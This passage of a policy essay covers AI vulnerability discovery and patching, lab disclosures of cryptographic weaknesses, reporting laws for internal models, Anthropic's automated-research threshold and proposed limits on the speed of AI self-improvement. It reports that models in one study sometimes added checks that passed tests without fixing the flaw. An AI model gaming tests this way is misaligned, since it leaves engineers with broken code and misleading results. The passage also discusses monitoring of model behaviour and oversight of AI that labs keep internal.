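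The higher count seems more useful for judging how much safer the software has become, since a repair makes software safer whether or not anyone answers an email. It still leaves a large backlog, though not all of it is dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without independent checks, and some of those may be false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor, and had nine still to assess. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a September review, found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

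Maintainers therefore have to examine every report before they know which ones matter. Outside security firms can do some of this work, and they confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed, but they are slow too. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said the company was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. The new service sends reports that no human has reviewed directly to projects that agree to receive them. This speeds up reporting by leaving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle.

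Waiting also wastes effort. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck counted two duplicate findings in September and 1,670 in November, though some of these may only reflect late record-keeping. When several people search the same code with similar tools, they find many of the same flaws, so the totals overstate how much the extra searching adds.

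Glasswing supports Narayanan and Kapoor more than one might expect from software, where nobody has to build a factory or run a clinical trial. A large gain in capability ended the shortage of discovered flaws, but then there were too few people to verify and repair them. Unlike a year of treatment in a clinical trial, though, checking flaws and writing patches is work that a better AI could do. If models learn to do both reliably, this part of the delay could shrink quickly.

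AI models can't yet patch software vulnerabilities reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex vulnerabilities. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without also breaking something. They often protected only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The researchers conclude that AI patching still needs close oversight from engineers who know the code. They chose hard cases, so models probably do better on routine flaws, and they didn't test Mythos.

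Businesses have had more success patching their own code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, they used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. This rate of about 700 a week is some thirty times that of Anthropic's open-source work, although the flaws may have been easier to fix and nobody has published an independent check of the patches. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who does the work. A company can order its own engineers to fix its code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The same AI can therefore bring quick results in one organisation and slow ones in another, which suggests that the owners of a system can do more to reduce this delay than its users can.

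A patch protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

### When slow diffusion adds to the danger

A slow final stage mostly delays the benefit of a drug, but in security it can add to the harm. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as someone finds it, while defenders have to check it, repair it and distribute the patch. A model that greatly speeds up discovery but barely speeds up repair therefore gives attackers more time, if they have access to a similar model. Anthropic expected many companies to develop such models soon.

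The damage has been small so far. VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two, which it takes as a sign that warnings about Mythos were exaggerated. But conditions were unusually favourable, because Anthropic limited access to the model and kept many flaws secret until maintainers had time to respond. The low number is weak evidence of what would have happened if attackers had received the model on the same day as Apple and Microsoft.

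Glasswing gave defenders a head start that they could only partly use. Anthropic has since reorganised access into three tiers to bring in more defenders, but specialists interviewed in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still consider repair the main bottleneck. More defenders with the model will find more flaws, but their reports will go to maintainers who already have a backlog. A longer head start would help only if companies also used it to pay for more people or better tools to repair the software.

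## Governing capability gains that stay inside the lab

Anthropic chose to tell defenders what Mythos Preview could do and let them use it. A lab can instead keep a model to itself, and people outside may not know it exists. This is a hard case for Narayanan and Kapoor, whose policy proposals rely heavily on society learning about AI by watching people use it.

### What resilience relies on

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". For example, a hospital is resilient if it can keep treating patients when its computers fail. They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licences, export controls on chips or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

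Narayanan and Kapoor propose policies that they expect to help however AI develops. Some would protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. Others would help governments respond, by funding research on risks, hiring technical experts and requiring developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent. They also want early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They are more cautious about promoting open models and competition among developers, which could make a superintelligence harder to control.

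Governments can learn a great deal from products in use, because outsiders can study how people use them and incidents show where they fail. Slow diffusion then gives people time to respond before the technology is widespread. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system on less important work before using it for consequential decisions.

Much of this is missing when only the lab that built a model uses it. There are no customers to study. The lab is usually the first to learn of incidents, and may be the only one unless an agent reaches someone else's systems. The lab can also start using a new model on its own research infrastructure soon after training, so the trial period may be very short.

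Resilience measures that don't depend on customers are still available when a lab keeps its gains internal. A bank can strengthen its security without knowing what any lab has built, and an employee can report a danger that the company has kept quiet. Narayanan and Kapoor generally want regulators to focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, but they make an exception for transparency rules, so their view allows for such rules on internal models.

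### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

The clearest test so far became public on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Unreleased models have also settled major open problems in mathematics.

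The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so an organisation has to move to a different cryptographic method rather than correct a programming mistake. The findings don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that NIST, the US standards agency, selected to withstand future quantum computers. The labs say there is no immediate threat to the public. They haven't named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

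Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government first. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in a separate notice that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the labs and the government coordinated their statements. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic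 disaster is imminent.

Resilience worked well here because officials could warn the public before any known attack and had a replacement to recommend. NIST began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 to prepare for quantum computers, and published the first standards in 2024. The same standards now protect against weaknesses that AI found. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that some defences help however AI develops.

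But the warning depended on the labs choosing to look for such weaknesses, report them, and consult officials on "what to disclose and when". Because they are also withholding the exact timeline, outsiders can't check how quickly they reported. If both had kept quiet, the government might have had no reason to hurry until an attacker or another researcher found the same weaknesses. The Rupture Brief describes this knowledge as becoming "the private holding" of two labs and the officials they consult.

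Secrecy may not protect the findings for long. Two labs made them independently, so a third could too, and the joint statement notes that labs outside the US do research too. The labs have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, since anyone who stole either could skip the research.

The two companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. So even companies with some of the best AI and full knowledge of the weaknesses may need about half a year to switch. Most organisations will probably need longer, and the experience of Glasswing suggests that many will be slow to act on a warning. Switching also can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and might decrypt later.

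### Preparing without knowing what labs have

Kapoor and Narayanan defended resilience earlier in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to Derek Thompson. They accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so their case for resilience depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

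Kapoor and Narayanan argue that much of this preparation can start now. Governments can pay for AI-assisted security tests at schools, hospitals and power companies that couldn't otherwise afford them. They can also track dangerous materials and require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders. None of this requires knowing what a lab's best model can do. Kapoor and Narayanan also point to fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have for years found flaws far faster than people can, and anyone can download them, but they became mainly a tool for defence.

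The cryptography case only partly supports this argument. Officials could develop the new standards, which were available in 2024, without knowing what labs would discover. But Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to adopt them. After their models found the weaknesses, the companies had a reason to move faster and changed their plans.

Critics argue that internal use shortens this warning time. Suppose rivals need nine months to match a dangerous capability after a lab develops it. If the lab tells officials at once, they have nine months to prepare. If it uses the model privately for six months and officials learn about it only on release, they have three. Faster research could shorten both preparation periods, because rivals would also catch up sooner.

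Chan and colleagues expect the loss to matter most where defence depends on physical work. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attack and defence. But a biological virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine, then give it to one person at a time. If an intelligence explosion compressed years of progress into months, designing a virus could become much faster while vaccinating a population took nearly as long as before.

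Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restricting access to AI would gain little time, because adversaries can match the best models within months. Yet a few months could be enough for a bank to replace its most important cryptography. Their reply is a better argument against relying on secrecy than against requiring labs to share what they know. Both they and their critics support transparency and auditing, yet they acknowledge that the US federal government has taken no concrete action on either.

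### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, explicitly covers internal use. The largest developers must explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assessed those risks, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. But the law requires a detailed public report on a new model only when the company makes the model available to others.

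New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. In the European Union, companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The code calls for them to assess serious risks throughout a model's life. It is less clear how far the rules cover a model that a company never puts on the European market. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important limits in the Act's duty to report incidents, and argues that regulators should interpret that duty in light of its purpose so that incidents inside labs are reported. LawAI suggests that US state laws may also be poorly suited to such incidents.

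Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either cover automated research inadequately or don't specify which figures a lab must report. They suggest requiring labs to report such figures in a standard form and to explain how they decide to use a model more widely inside the lab. Officials would then learn about a change in the research process before it produced a dangerous model, which they can't do from an incident report.

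Officials would still need a way to check what labs tell them. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring outside tests before a lab uses a model internally, or placing auditors inside companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at power plants. METR's work at Anthropic is a voluntary version of such auditing, but the company could remove any non-public information from what METR published. An official inspector with a duty to report to the government could share commercial secrets with it while keeping them from competitors.

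### How Anthropic's threshold works

Labs also set rules for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as current. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the policy's threshold for automated research.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that there are two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, doesn't seem close to that. The other way depends on the pace of progress and has three conditions:

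- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

To decide what pace of progress is normal, Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen under those conditions. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the threshold refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. This makes the threshold much harder to meet, because a lab's overall pace of progress rises by less than its researchers' productivity.

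Anthropic said it based its conclusion that it had met the threshold on its overall pace and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written that it didn't think Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is going.

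There is good reason to count expectations, because a lab that waited for clear measurements could act too late. A model's test scores show how well the research behind it went only after that research is over. In the first version of its filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

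But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast because they haven't seen it. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR could at least examine the data behind its earlier finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July. The announcement is strong evidence that the company takes automated research seriously, since it has access to the forecasts and told investors about the risk, but it is weaker evidence that research has doubled in speed.

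Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The policy calls for records of critical development work, and for AI systems that look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and models. Anthropic also plans more security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and outside review of its risk reports. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

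Earlier versions of the policy were stricter on paper. They tied each level of capability to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticises the company for abandoning a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. A defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. That is a fair answer, but it also means the old promise protected the public less than it seemed to. Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

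The public learned from a document for investors that Anthropic had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A private lab in the same position might not have had to tell anyone.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Several proposals would slow automated research itself. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the United States could start with its own companies. They argue that this would slow Chinese labs too, because the American models available to copy would be less capable and there would be fewer advanced methods to steal.

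Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved towards this position. In June he called for mandatory tests of dangerous abilities, including automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that labs must slow capability growth so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In its October roadmap, Anthropic treats the speed of research as a separate problem from the release of dangerous models and promises a policy framework by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

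In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause, which he considers infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. He instead proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside labs with employee-like access. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally.

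The speed limit applies directly to internal use, since a lab would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. The company is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. This goes somewhat further than Mowshowitz expected, as he took its October filing as a sign that it would not pace the frontier alone.

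A simple calculation shows when such a wait would matter, assuming that work on each model cannot begin until the previous one finishes its waiting period.

| Time needed to build each model | Models per year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

The 14-day wait would hardly affect a lab that needs three months to build a model. If automation cut that to ten days, the same wait would more than halve the number of models the lab could build, and a 90-day wait would prevent most of the acceleration. A speed limit therefore has little effect while research is slow and a larger effect as research speeds up. The wait is also a version of the trial period that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from cautious organisations, since it would give the lab time to test a model before relying on it.

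The table exaggerates the effect, because a lab could keep working with its previous model during the wait. The rule would also be hard to enforce. A model that fixes a bug in training code has helped build its successor, even if its user was doing routine maintenance. Someone inside the lab would have to see how staff use each model, so a speed limit probably can't work without evaluators or inspectors.

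It isn't clear that any of these tools would have forced the labs to disclose the weaknesses in cryptography. When researchers ask a model to look for a flaw and it finds one, that isn't necessarily an incident.

| Tool | Would it have required disclosure? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not promptly, though a summary of internal risks might have mentioned the findings |
| RAISE Act | Probably not, unless the discovery counted as a safety incident |
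| EU code of practice | Unclear, especially for a model not on the market |
| Anthropic's threshold | No, because it concerns the pace of research |
| Outside assessment | Only if assessors saw the findings and had a duty to report them |
| Speed limit | No, but it could give people time to discover a danger |

A more direct rule would require labs to tell the government promptly when an internal model finds a serious weakness in widely used technology. The two labs did this voluntarily, so the rule would mainly affect a company that preferred to keep the discovery for itself.

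### Who would hold the power

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restrictions on AI would give control of it to a few companies and officials. If only a few companies are allowed to build frontier models, only their researchers can study those models closely, and many products come to depend on the same systems. Governments may also keep asking for more control as the technology spreads. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping.

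Some supporters of pacing share this concern. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every lab except a favoured one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A limit that applied equally to every lab could help the leading lab keep its lead.

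Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A ban on releasing a model could do all three. A speed limit passed by a legislature would also act early, but it would go through the normal process and restrict the lab whose use of the model creates the risk. A duty to report dangerous discoveries would restrict even less. By this test, rules on internal use need less justification than rules on what companies may release. This fits Narayanan's later preference for regulating a closed research loop over limiting computing power.

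Leaving labs alone can also concentrate power. A company that keeps its best model for itself has an ability that nobody else can use or study, even without government restrictions. Chan and colleagues fear that someone with secret access to such a model could use it against the institutions meant to check their power. Narayanan and Kapoor's usual remedy is to make AI widely available for defence, but publishing the cryptographic findings at once would have helped attackers before most defenders could switch. Telling a government first avoids that danger, but gives its officials a secret they could use for spying before they warn anyone.
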